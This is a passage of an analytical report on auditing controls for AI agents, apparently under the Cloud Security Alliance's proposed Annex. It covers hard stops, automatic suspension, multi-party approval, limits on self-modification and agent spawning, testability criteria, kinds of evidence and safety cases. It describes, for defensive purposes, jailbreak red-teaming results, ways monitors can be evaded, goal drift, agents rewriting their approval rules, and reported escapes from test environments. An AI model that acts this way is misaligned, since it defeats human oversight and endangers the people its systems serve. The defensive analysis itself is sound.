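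No one in this scenario neglected a control. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an independent assessment of the provider focuses on the components, processes and data the provider is responsible for. These include the update but not the utilities' emergency plans. The guidelines for customers have them review their provider's audits and share findings that might affect others in the supply chain. But the two utilities are customers of the same company, not part of each other's supply chain, and one may not know which model the other uses.

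A new control is needed only where one is missing. A vague control needs a criterion, such as a maximum response time. A control that covers only one point in time needs evidence from the whole period, or a trigger for reassessment that the company can't ignore. If a failure involves several organisations, they have to share information and perhaps take part in a joint test. Writing a new control for every gap would leave the Annex with several versions of the same control, some no clearer than the original.

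### The controls proposed in March 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance's March 2026 draft proposes six new controls: a written boundary on autonomy, a hard stop within 60 seconds, automatic suspension, approval by three parties, a ban on self-modification, and limits on creating further agents. The Alliance convened the expert group in June, after the draft was written, so the group may change or discard any of these controls.

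Two of the controls contain a number. Neither number appears in the April announcement, on the project page or in the Cloud Security Alliance's August press release, so the Alliance's public case for the Annex does not explain them. Both can still be compared with what particular deployments would need.

**A written boundary on autonomy** would fix the vagueness of AIS-11. For the grid, it might permit the agent to open up to two breakers in ten minutes, exclude any breaker that supplies a hospital, and require the agent to stop when two sensors disagree. It takes little more than staff time to write the boundary and revise it whenever the agent gets a new task. But unless the software enforces the limits, the boundary breaks no link in the chain, and an assessor who accepted the document as sufficient would have checked very little. It is more useful as the standard for testing the action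 gating.

**A hard stop within 60 seconds** fills the clearest gap in the catalogue. Whether 60 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm grows:

time allowed for the stop = time until the harm becomes catastrophic − time needed to notice it

Suppose the grid agent opens a breaker every two seconds and the region goes dark after the twentieth. That takes about 40 seconds, so a 60-second stop would come too late even if an operator pressed the button at once. With the interlock in place, the operator would have much longer. For the million office agents that lose $200 an hour each, a minute's delay costs about $3.3 million in total. Even an hour's delay would cost $200 million, well below California's threshold of $1 billion. Because one limit can't suit both cases, the Annex could require each deployer to calculate its own and treat 60 seconds as a default for companies that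 can't justify a longer limit.

The clock also needs a defined start and finish. It might start when the agent first does something wrong, when an alarm sounds or when a person presses the button, and these could be half an hour apart. It should stop only when the agent can no longer act, including through commands still waiting in a queue.

Stopping the agent can also cause harm. A grid needs constant balancing, so a person or another system must take over immediately. A laboratory agent may be cooling a reaction that becomes dangerous if the cooling ends. In both cases the system should go into a safe state, as in SP 800-53's "Safe Mode", rather than simply switch off. The hard stop also doesn't reclose breakers that are already open, so link 5 needs separate controls.

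**Automatic suspension** halts the agent without waiting for a person, which would resolve the vagueness of "timely" in LOG-05. It is also the only realistic way to stop a system that can do its damage in 40 seconds. The drawback is false alarms. If the detector wrongly reacts to one decision in 10,000, it will suspend the grid agent about 315 times a year. On the earlier figures, the agent acts on a dangerously false reading once in five years, so there would be nearly 1,600 false suspensions for every justified one.

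Each false suspension hands control of the grid to people at short notice, and some handovers will go wrong. Suppose the detector catches nine out of ten of the cases that staff would miss. At a utility with no approval step, the expected rate of three-day blackouts falls from 0.02 to 0.002 a year. That gain disappears if one handover in about 17,500 causes such a blackout. At a utility with a good approval step, the rate is already 0.001 without the detector, so one bad handover in about 350,000 would cancel the gain. The same control could therefore make one utility safer and another more dangerous. An assessor needs the false-alarm rate and the record of past handovers as well as proof that the suspension works.

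**Approval by three parties** would make GRC-15 more specific about who has to agree. How much the third approver adds depends on how independent the approvers' mistakes are. If each wrongly approves 5% of bad commands and their mistakes are independent, two approvers let through 0.25% and three let through 0.0125%. But if four-fifths of each approver's mistakes come from a false reading that all of them see, two let through about 4.01% and three about 4.00%. In that case, the utility would do better to buy a second sensor than to add a third approver.

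Three approvers make more sense if they know different things. For an unusual synthesis, a chemist could judge the substance, a safety officer could judge the laboratory, and the model provider might know of a recent fault in the model. Including the provider would also partly close the gap between organisations. But if each party is available 95% of the time, all three are available only 86% of the time, and about one request in seven has to wait. This delay makes the control unsuitable for routine grid operations and for stopping the agent, which should never need more than one person. It would suit rare decisions that can wait, such as giving the agent access to more breakers or restarting it after a hard stop.

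**A ban on self-modification** applies to scenarios in which an agent evades control, for example by rewriting its own approval rules. It would not help in the grid scenario, where the agent misreads a sensor without modifying itself. The catalogue has related objectives on authorising changes and checking the integrity of models, but their titles suggest that they cover changes people make to the agent, not changes the agent makes to itself.

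The effect of a ban on self-modification depends on how the ban defines it. If it covers only the model's weights, the numbers set during training, it will rarely matter, because an agent in a customer's system usually has no access to them. If it covers everything that affects later behaviour, it also forbids agents to keep notes from one day to the next, as many useful agents do. A narrower rule would forbid an agent to alter its permissions, its approval rules, its monitoring or the mechanism that stops it. The burden would fall mainly on companies that use coding agents to maintain their own agent software, which would need a person, or at least a separate system, to approve changes to those parts.

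**Limits on creating further agents** are also missing from the existing controls, and this gap does affect the grid. IAM-18 restricts the tools of each agent separately. If an agent may open two breakers in ten minutes and can create nine others with the same permission, the group can open twenty in that time. Capping how many agents each one may create isn't enough, because if every agent creates just two, there will be 2,047 agents after ten generations. The limit has to apply to the total number of agents that descend from the original, and they should share one allowance of breakers, money or reagents. The hard stop has to halt all of them as well, including any that the original agent started on another company's servers.

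This limit slows work down, since dividing a large task among many agents is often the reason for using them. A shared allowance slows it less than a low cap on the number of agents, because a hundred agents can still read documents in parallel but can't open more than two breakers in total.

None of the six controls deals directly with the two neighbouring utilities. Limits on each agent would make the blackout smaller, but both utilities would still receive the faulty update on the same day. To prevent that, the provider would have to update customers that depend on each other on different days. It can do this only if the utilities tell it whom they rely on in an emergency, and no objective in the AICM's customer guidelines for audits, supervision or monitoring covers this disclosure.

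## What makes a control testable

Assessors will need a consistent way to judge whichever controls the expert group chooses. A control is testable if two competent assessors with the same access would reach the same verdict on it, and if some possible observation would lead them to fail it.

A rule can meet one of these conditions without the other. LOG-05's requirement for "timely" action meets only the second, because the utility could clearly fail it but assessors would disagree about borderline delays. A requirement that the utility take "the steps it considers appropriate" would meet only the first, because assessors would all have to pass anything it did.

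The Alliance could measure agreement in its 2027 pilots by having two assessors judge the same deployments separately. The raw figure can mislead when most deployments pass. Suppose each assessor fails ten deployments out of 100, and only three of those ten are the same. They agree on 86 deployments, which sounds respectable, but two people who each failed ten at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

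(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two assessors are applying quite different standards.

### Measurable, documented and automated controls

A control can be testable without involving a measurement. For example, if a control requires that a utility's AI agent be unable to open the breaker that supplies a hospital, an assessor can test it by trying to open the breaker from the agent's account. The utility may also count the agent's alarms every day, but a control based on that count isn't testable until someone sets a limit, because without one no count would fail it.

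An assessor can test the claim that the utility has a written oversight policy, but the test establishes only that the document exists.

Automation affects how much effort a test takes more than whether the test is possible. NIST has developed concepts for automating the assessment of most, but not all, of the controls in SP 800-53. A surprise drill in which operators must take manual control of the grid needs people present, but assessors could easily agree on whether the operators succeeded. A dashboard might produce a "drift score" every minute even if nobody knows which score is dangerous.

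### The accountants' conditions

Accountants faced this problem long before AI, because clients ask them to vouch for things as different as floor space and corporate governance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an auditor may take on such work only if there are suitable criteria, which must have four attributes. The approval step for the grid agent illustrates each one:

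- **Relevance.** The criterion must bear on the subject. The hours of training that operators have completed say little about whether they would catch a bad command.
- **Objectivity.** The criterion must be free from bias. It would be biased if the utility could choose which commands to test.
- **Measurability.** The criterion must allow reasonably consistent measurements, whether in numbers or in words. "Timely" does not.
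- **Completeness.** The criterion must not omit any factor that would change the conclusion. It would be incomplete if it covered the agent's main connection to the breakers but not a maintenance connection that bypasses approval.

Measurability is close to the first half of testability. Competent people who use the same criterion should ordinarily obtain "materially similar measurements", and an auditor should decline the work if the criterion is too vague for that, even if the work is only a lighter review with less assurance. The PCAOB accepts that auditors will sometimes disagree, because many evaluations need considerable judgement. None of the four attributes expressly requires that a control be able to fail, so the Annex would have to add that condition.

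The same objective can also have several suitable criteria. In the PCAOB's example, one company might define customer satisfaction as resolving every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, while another might define it by repeat purchases within three months. The same company could pass under one definition and fail under the other. If the Annex let each utility choose its own criterion for human oversight, two assessors could both be right and still produce results that aren't comparable.

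Auditors can ordinarily treat criteria as suitable if a group of experts developed them through due process, including a period for public comment. Neither the April nor the July timetable for the Annex mentions public comment. Without public comment, an auditor working to this standard would first have to check the Annex's criteria against the four attributes.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is revising its attestation standards, which SOC 2 auditors follow. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, the drafters wanted requirements that apply across many subjects but remain "sufficiently precise to minimize inappropriate diversity in practice". The Annex's requirements must also be both broad and precise, since they have to cover power grids, laboratories and office software.

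### Determination statements

An assessor can rarely judge a whole control in one go. NIST's SP 800-53A, which NIST (2025) most recently updated with Release 5.2.0, breaks each control into determination statements that an assessor can check one at a time. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt these procedures for companies that hold sensitive government information. One of their examples concerns privileged accounts, such as those of system administrators. The assessor determines whether:

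1. the company has defined which people or roles may have privileged accounts;
2. only those people or roles have them;
3. the holders use ordinary accounts for work that has nothing to do with security.

The assessor has three methods. Examining means studying documents, settings and records, such as a system-generated list of privileged accounts. Interviewing means questioning people, such as the administrators who use those accounts. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual and expected results, for example by trying to change a security setting from an ordinary account. A control is testable only if at least one of these methods could produce an unfavourable finding.

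The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding applies when something may be wrong or when the assessor could not obtain enough information. This is a good rule for the Annex to copy, because a company that withheld its logs could not pass by default.

One of the format's two weaknesses is that the first statement contains a blank for the company to fill in, which NIST calls an organisation-defined parameter. A company that named all 4,000 of its employees could satisfy the first two statements without restricting anyone. Similarly, a utility could define a "high-impact" command as one that opens more than fifty breakers. The Annex should therefore limit what a company can enter in these blanks, or require it to derive the values from the scenario that brought the company into scope.

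The other weakness is that assessors choose their own methods. Ross and Pillitteri list documents, people and mechanisms to select from but do not prescribe how many. One assessor might read the access policy while another tries to get around it, and they could easily reach different verdicts. This flexibility makes sense for a procedure that has to fit thousands of companies, but a criterion for a catastrophic risk should name the method that decides the result.

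The AICM's audit steps resemble determination statements, but many of them stop at the process. For GRC-15, the objective on human supervision, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) has six steps. The auditor checks that the company has:

- documented its processes for human oversight;
- complied with regulations and industry practice;
- taken a risk-based approach;
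- implemented the processes "concretely and appropriately";
- monitored them with metrics;
- reviewed them periodically.

A company could probably pass all six steps even if its operators approved every command within a second of seeing it, because none sets a limit for any metric.

### The parts of a testable statement

A testable statement has six parts: the system covered, the triggering condition, the required response, the threshold, the permitted exceptions, and the observation that determines whether the control passes or fails. Suppose the utility starts with the sentence "The agent must stop when sensors disagree."

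The control has to define which systems count as "the agent", because otherwise the utility could test last year's version. The definition might cover the live grid agent, any agents it creates, and every model version the provider installs during the assessment period.

The triggering condition also needs numbers, since two sensors on the same line will nearly always differ slightly. It might be a difference of more than 10% that lasts five seconds. The control system could then be required to block the agent's breaker commands and alert an operator. SP 800-53's fail-safe control also pairs failures with responses. However, its guidance, which Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduces, allows "doing nothing" as one of the steps, which may be right for some failures but not for this one.

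The threshold sets how fast or how reliable the response must be, such as within two seconds in every trial. Exceptions cover cases where the rule would do harm or make no sense, such as a sensor that engineers have taken out of service. Exceptions need limits, because if the utility could declare a sensor out of service after the alarm, it could excuse any failure. This exception should therefore require a log entry made before the alarm and expire after, say, four hours.

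Finally, the statement specifies the observation that will show whether the control worked. The assessor might feed a false reading from one sensor into the control system and check the breakers' logs for agent commands sent after the two seconds. The agent's own log would be poor evidence, because a faulty agent might record that it had stopped when it hadn't.

### Three statements rewritten

**"Human oversight shall be meaningful."** People can disagree about both the noun and the adjective. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that writers on AI often confuse oversight with control, which they describe as acting before or during an event. They warn that requirements for "human oversight" may write vague or inconsistent interpretations into the rules. For the grid, the utility mainly needs control in this sense, since a review the next morning can't keep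 the lights on. A full version might read:

> If a command from the grid agent or any agent it creates would bring the number of breakers opened in ten minutes above two, the control system holds the command until a qualified operator approves it. The operator can see at least one measurement that the agent did not use. If nobody answers within three minutes, the system rejects the command. The only exception is an emergency that the shift manager has already declared and logged. The control fails if any held command reaches a breaker without approval. It also fails if operators, given 40 unsafe and 40 safe test commands without warning, approve more than two of the unsafe ones or reject more than four of the safe ones.

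The limit of two in 40 matches the earlier assumption that operators wrongly approve one in 20 bad commands, though 40 trials would be far too few to establish that rate with much confidence. The test also limits rejections of safe commands, because an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A separate block would have to keep the test commands from reaching the real breakers.

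This version covers less than the original sentence. An assessor can't use it to determine whether the operators understand the agent's plans over a whole day, or whether the utility should have given an agent this job, but they couldn't have used the original to determine those things either.

**"The system can be halted."** The difficulty here is "can". Almost any system can be halted by someone, eventually, if only by cutting its power. SP 800-53 has a somewhat better version. In myctrl.tools' *IR-4(5) Automatic Disabling Of System*, a copy of the control's text, the system must have a configurable capability to disable itself when it detects certain security violations. The organisation chooses the violations, and considers whether shutting down would conflict with its need to keep operating. The control has no time limit and doesn't define "disable". For the grid, the statement might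 become:

> When the duty operator presses the stop button, a separate mechanism withdraws breaker access from the grid agent and all its descendants and deletes their queued commands. This mechanism shares no server, account or network link with the agent. Within ten seconds of the press, the agents' commands stop reaching the breakers and operators have manual control. The agents may keep read-only access to the sensors. The control fails if, in any trial, the breakers' logs show a command from the agents after those ten seconds, or if operators can't open and close a test breaker by hand. The trials include one with the agent sending commands at its maximum rate and one with the main network link down.

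The ten seconds come from the scenario in which the region loses power after about 40 seconds. If an alarm sounds after 16 seconds and the operator takes another ten to press the button, 14 seconds remain, four more than the ten. The last sentence defines the Alliance's phrase "under pressure". Another utility might face different pressures, but its assessors would at least know which ones to apply.

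**"Goal drift is detected."** Goal drift is a gradual change in what an agent is trying to achieve, and it would matter a great deal for an agent that runs for months. The control statement can easily specify the system covered and the response, which could be suspension, but the trigger is hard to specify because there is no agreed unit for measuring goal drift.

Suppose the grid agent has instructions to keep the supply stable and, where possible, cheap. Over six months it keeps less and less generating capacity in reserve. One assessor concludes that the agent has begun to put cost ahead of stability. Another points out that fuel prices rose over the same period, so an agent with unchanged goals might have done the same. Both assessors have complete records, but the records fit either explanation, so more access to the same kind of record wouldn't settle the disagreement.

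The available measures of an agent's goals have different faults. The utility could ask the agent about its goals, but the answer may not match what drives its actions. The utility could also read the agent's written reasoning, but this may be incomplete. The closest method to calibration is for researchers to train a model to pursue a known wrong goal and check whether a detector notices. Success would show that the detector finds the goals researchers thought to plant, but not that it would find a goal that emerged slowly in use.

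The existing catalogue doesn't solve the problem. For AIS-03, on security metrics, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that a model provider has defined metrics. It gives "drift events" as an example but doesn't define the term. In machine learning, "drift" often means that the incoming data have changed since training, which can happen without any change in the agent's goals. Two providers could therefore count different things as drift and both pass.

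As a substitute, the utility could run the agent through the same 200 simulated emergencies each week and suspend it if the number in which it keeps too little reserve rises from a baseline of six to 16 or more. Two assessors would agree on whether the utility had done this. But the test detects only changes in behaviour in those emergencies, and an agent could change its goal without changing its behaviour in any of them. The criterion should be called a check for changed behaviour, because calling it "goal drift is detected" would mislead customers about what was tested.

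### Optimising for the test

The goal-drift example supports the main objection to testable wording, that it displaces what matters most. A committee with limited time will write criteria for logs, buttons and approval screens because these can be tested. The agent's goals, the quality of the operators' judgement and the decision to deploy the agent may get no criterion, and companies will spend their safety budgets on whatever the assessor checks. When NIST (2021) released a draft of SP 800-53A, it wrote that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results".

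Companies may also learn to pass the test without reducing the risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Suppose the utility's operators catch 98% of unsafe commands of the kinds they have rehearsed, but only 60% of other unsafe commands. If all 40 unsafe commands in the test are of the rehearsed kinds, the operators will approve fewer than one on average, and the utility will almost certainly pass, even though its protection against an unfamiliar fault is much worse than the result indicates.

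Vague wording is a poor defence against this, because a company that wants to pass with little effort can do so more easily when "appropriate" oversight is enough. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that the push for high-volume SOC reports, with promises of "fast and easy" work, may reduce quality and objectivity. Commercial pressure contributes more to that problem than wording does, but precise criteria would leave a hurried auditor less room to skip the difficult part.

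A better defence is to base criteria on outcomes. NIST says an assessment should establish whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. "Operators reject unsafe commands" is harder to satisfy with little effort than "operators complete a training course", because the company has to produce the result, whatever method it uses. But nobody can wait for a three-day blackout to see whether the controls prevent it, so the criterion has to use an outcome from earlier in the chain of events. That outcome is only as informative as the analysis that connects it to the blackout.

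Unannounced variation deals more directly with rehearsal. The Annex would state the criterion but not the test cases, which would stay secret. If half of the 40 unsafe commands were of unfamiliar kinds, the operators in the example would approve about eight of the 40 (20 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.4 = 8.4), and the utility would fail. Assessments would be less consistent, since one assessor might happen to choose harder cases than another. The Annex could reduce this inconsistency by defining, say, ten types of unsafe command and requiring every assessor to draw four of each from a common pool. Someone would then have to replace the cases as they leaked.

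Neither method helps with goal drift, so the Annex should record a judgement on it instead of a pass or fail. The assessor would describe the evidence, give a view and the reasons for it, and say what might change that view. Under rules like the PCAOB's, this judgement would have to stay outside the auditor's formal opinion, because the criterion is too vague to support one. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the pilot audits to prove the controls "auditable and meaningful". Dropping every objective that is hard to audit would make the controls auditable but less meaningful. These judgements should appear on the same page as the passes, because customers will probably remember forty passes on the first page better than a doubt about the agent's goals in an appendix.

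## What each kind of evidence can show

Even when a criterion defines failure precisely, the assessor still has to judge a system that runs mostly when no assessor is watching. The available evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, is policies and interviews, configuration the assessor inspects, operating logs, adversarial test results, drills, and incident records. The order is only rough because a carefully checked log is stronger evidence than a drill that everyone knew about in advance.

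### Admissibility

An assessor should check four things before relying on any evidence. Suppose the utility supplies a spreadsheet of every command its grid agent sent to the breakers last year.

- **Origin.** The assessor needs to know who or what produced the evidence. Exporting the commands directly from the breakers' control system is safer than accepting a spreadsheet that the utility's staff prepared.
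- **Integrity.** Nobody should have been able to change the evidence afterwards. Staff can edit a spreadsheet, but not a log on storage that accepts only new entries.
- **Completeness.** The evidence should cover everything in its scope. The assessor can compare the number of commands with a count from a separate system.
- **Age.** The evidence should concern the system now in use. If the provider replaced the model in October, the commands from March came from a different agent.

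These rules need to be strict only for evidence in the company's favour. An anonymous recording of the agent opening forty breakers might fail all four, but the assessor should still follow it up.

### Policies, interviews and configuration

A policy shows what a company has decided, but not what its software does. Interviews have the same limit, though they can reveal undocumented problems. For example, a night-shift operator might say that everyone approves everything during a storm. The assessor should choose whom to interview, because the utility would probably offer its most careful shift manager.

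Configuration is better evidence because it determines what the software will do. Seeing that the approval gate is set to hold any command that would open more than two breakers in ten minutes supports a claim about design effectiveness. The assessor should read the setting from the live system, because a screenshot could come from a test copy. Even then, a maintenance connection might bypass the gate, or someone might have switched the gate on that morning. A complete history of changes to the setting would show when the gate was switched on, but not whether a connection bypasses it.

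### Operating logs

Logs cover a whole period, so they can support a claim about operating effectiveness. However, a command that bypassed the gate would leave no entry in the gate's log. Suppose that log lists 400 held commands in a year, each approved by an operator, while the breakers' logs contain 412 occasions when the agent exceeded the limit. The assessor would then need to explain the other twelve.

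Something similar happened at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses filters called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so an assessor who sampled the classifiers' logs would have missed the unprotected traffic and found nothing wrong.

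Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors and other platform users had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

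This is reassuring, but how much depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful conversations. An assessor could measure that by planting known harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the model misses.

The failure also affected Anthropic's February 2026 report, which had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. An assessor should therefore first list every route by which people or software can reach the model, and then ask for the logs from each one.

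### Adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, someone tries to make the control fail. A successful attack disproves the claim that the control always works, but a failed attack supports only the claim that a tester with that much skill, time and access did not make it fail.

The best public evidence on safeguards against catastrophic misuse comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding one in every system it had tested. It also reported that the time an expert needed to find one that worked reliably for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

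In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. A biological jailbreak took about five hours, while other harmful content took ten minutes, so a good result in biology is weak evidence about a model's other safeguards. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. An assessor therefore can't infer a model's resistance from its capability, or the reverse.

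The figures from 2026 are less systematic. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. This doesn't show a fall from seven hours, because it concerns a different kind of harm.

Six or seven hours would probably deter a curious amateur, but it is less than a day's work for a skilled attacker. These times support the claim that safeguards make misuse harder, but not the claim that they prevent it. They may also understate the protection if the red team was exempt from account closures, because such a test measures only the filter. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several layers of protection against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, access controls and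 a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. If monitoring closed an attacker's account every hour, a seven-hour attack would need seven accounts.

Such results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can do the expert's work, the number of hours an expert needed no longer measures protection well. A test result should therefore be admissible only for the exact version of the safeguards tested, and the assessor should repeat the test when a new type of attack appears.

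Monitors are systems that watch AI agents for harmful behaviour. A case study on tests of monitors, published by AISI in November 2026, found that the way testers select simulated attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that catches 99 of 100 types of attack will catch nothing if the attacker uses only the remaining type.

Testing models against a fixed set of attacks makes results comparable. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, tests models from several companies against widely accessible jailbreaks, covering offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Results varied widely across companies and types of harm. Several leading models missed FAR.AI's minimal standard, which requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of easily available jailbreaks.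 Failing is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, since the attacks require little skill. Companies can prepare for a known set of attacks, so passing is weaker evidence that the safeguards are strong.

An assessor who wants to use a company's own tests should ask for every attempt, including attacks that succeeded through flaws the company has since fixed. Results from different testers are easier to compare when the testers attack the same target. In October 2026, Anthropic described comparing an automated attack system with the bug bounties on its biological classifiers, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers for both. If the questions or classifiers had differed, they could have caused a difference in results that seemed to come from the testers.

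### Drills

A drill tests people and machinery together. If the grid operators take over from the agent within two minutes during an unannounced drill at three in the morning, that is evidence that they can respond quickly without warning, which examining the stop button could not show. The same drill at ten on a Tuesday, with five engineers standing by, would show much less. In a tabletop exercise, staff only describe what they would do, so it is closer to an interview than a drill.

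The grid drill should also begin with a fault that nobody has announced, so that it includes the time staff need to notice. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that some contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks. A drill that began with the tip would have measured only the 90 minutes.

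A drill should count as evidence only if the assessor chooses the date, takes the times from the breakers' logs rather than the organiser's notes, and sees the results of every drill in the period. The utility should hold another drill if half the control room staff have changed since the last one.

### Incident records

Real incidents test controls against faults and attackers that no tester chose. If a sensor fails in operation and the gate holds the resulting command, that is better evidence than a simulation of the same fault. A control's failure in a real incident is even more informative, because it can reveal a step in the sequence of events that the assessor had left out.

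An empty incident record is much weaker evidence, since it may mean only that nobody noticed anything. Companies also publish selectively. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. The report is useful for learning how attackers behave, but not for estimating what share of them Anthropic caught, because it includes only those the company found.

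Records of accidents have the same problem. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes them as attacks on real websites and points out that the company had not noticed them until then. A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by US Rep. Casar's office, asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no others.

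Two separate searches would give a rough answer to that question. Suppose one team finds 12 incidents in a utility's records, another finds 10, and 5 are the same. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is:

12 × 10 / 5 = 24

The two teams have found 17 different incidents, so about seven remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same incidents, for example because a setting had switched off logging.

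### What the AICM audit guidelines request

The AICM audit guidelines mention all six kinds of evidence, but not always for the controls that need them most. The quotations in the table come from the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for AI customers, except the line on AIS-13, which comes from its guidelines for model providers.

| Evidence | What the auditor checks or does | Operating effectiveness |
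|---|---|---|
| Policies and interviews | Whether "employees receive training" on agents (AIS-11) | Not reached |
| Configuration | "testing that unauthorized personnel cannot make changes" (CCC-04) | Only on the day of the test |
| Logs | Looks for "evidence of tampering or missing entries" (LOG-09) | Reached if the logs cover the whole period |
| Adversarial tests | "Review evidence of security testing" (AIS-13) | Depends on the provider's own tests |
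| Drills | Whether the company holds "drills or tabletop exercises" (SEF-01) | Not reached if a tabletop exercise is enough |
| Incident records | "Review historical AI application incidents" (CCC-07) | Reached for the incidents on record |

The guidelines are strongest on routine administration. For CCC-02, which covers testing changes before release, the auditor works from a complete set of records, as for AIS-04. For CCC-07, which covers detecting departures from an approved baseline, the guidelines go further by having the auditor "introduce edge case inputs challenging safety filters" to see whether the monitoring raises an alarm. This tests the control itself, although the guidelines don't set a maximum time for the alarm to be raised.

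The Annex's steps are weakest on limiting what an agent can do. IAM-18 restricts an agent to the tools it needs, but the steps for AI customers concern privacy and identity. In one, the auditor confirms that models "respect the consent preferences configured for customer users". A utility could pass every step while its agent had access to every breaker in the region. The steps may belong to a different objective. CCC-04 already contains a better method, which the Annex could adapt by having the auditor verify that the agent cannot use tools it does not need.

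When the Cloud Security Alliance opened a draft of its *AICM Auditing Guidelines* (2025) for comment, it described the auditing steps as "not exhaustive or prescriptive". A good auditor can therefore add missing tests, but a customer can't assume that every auditor will.

### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough to establish that a control works, so an assessor needs to combine several. A safety case does this through a structured argument that links a safety claim to its supporting evidence. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases. AISI uses the term for an argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, so a safety case for the grid agent would not apply to the chemistry agent.

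AISI has also published guidance on building up to such an argument. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduced a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose five principles form a step-by-step plan. A safeguards report that Anthropic published in May 2025 follows a similar order, starting with the threat and the plan for countering it, then presenting the test results, and finally judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. That judgement needs an argument, because a figure such as "seven hours" does not by itself show the level of risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such an argument in the form of a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

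Some claims in a safety case must establish that the evidence for other claims is reliable. For example, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a numbered claim about the results of the model's alignment assessment, followed by another that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. If the second claim is false, the results provide little evidence about the model's alignment.

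### A small case for the approval gate

Suppose the utility claims that its grid agent cannot open more than two breakers in ten minutes without an operator's approval. That claim depends on five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's commands pass through the gate | Network diagram; accounts with breaker access; match between the gate's log and the breakers' logs | A connection missing from the diagram |
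| The gate holds every command that would exceed the limit | Settings read from the live system; test commands | Combinations that nobody tested |
| The gate releases a held command only after an operator approves it | Trials with missing, late and refused approvals | Faults that occur only under heavy load |
| The agent cannot change the gate or approve its own commands | Access lists; attempts by an outside tester | Flaws that the tester missed |
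| All of this stayed true throughout the year | Complete change history; a weekly automatic trial | A brief change that nobody recorded |

If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the five claims, their confidence that all five hold should be about 77% if the claims are independent (0.95^5), and between 75% and 95% however the claims are related. A report that listed five well-supported claims would lead many readers to overestimate the chance that all of them hold.

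The logs support the claim that every command last year went through the gate, and the diagram supports the claim that the utility knows of no other route. Neither establishes that commands cannot bypass the gate. After the Hugging Face incident, a list of authorised connections is poor evidence that an agent has no other route, because the agent may be able to create unauthorised connections.

More testing would narrow this gap, but changing the design would narrow it more. The utility could make each breaker refuse any command above the limit unless it carries an approval code from a separate device that the agent cannot reach. The assessor could then examine, say, sixty breakers and one device instead of having to rule out every possible route across the network. The breakers and the device could still contain flaws, so the accurate claim would be that the agent cannot exceed the limit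 "by any route known to the utility or found by the assessor".

The gate only has to count breakers, which is an advantage over some controls on AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A safety case for that control would need a sixth claim, that the classifier recognises escape attempts. Neither case would show whether people respond well. The grid case supports the claim that an operator approves each large command, but it doesn't show whether the operator is right to approve it.

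### Confirmation bias and defeaters

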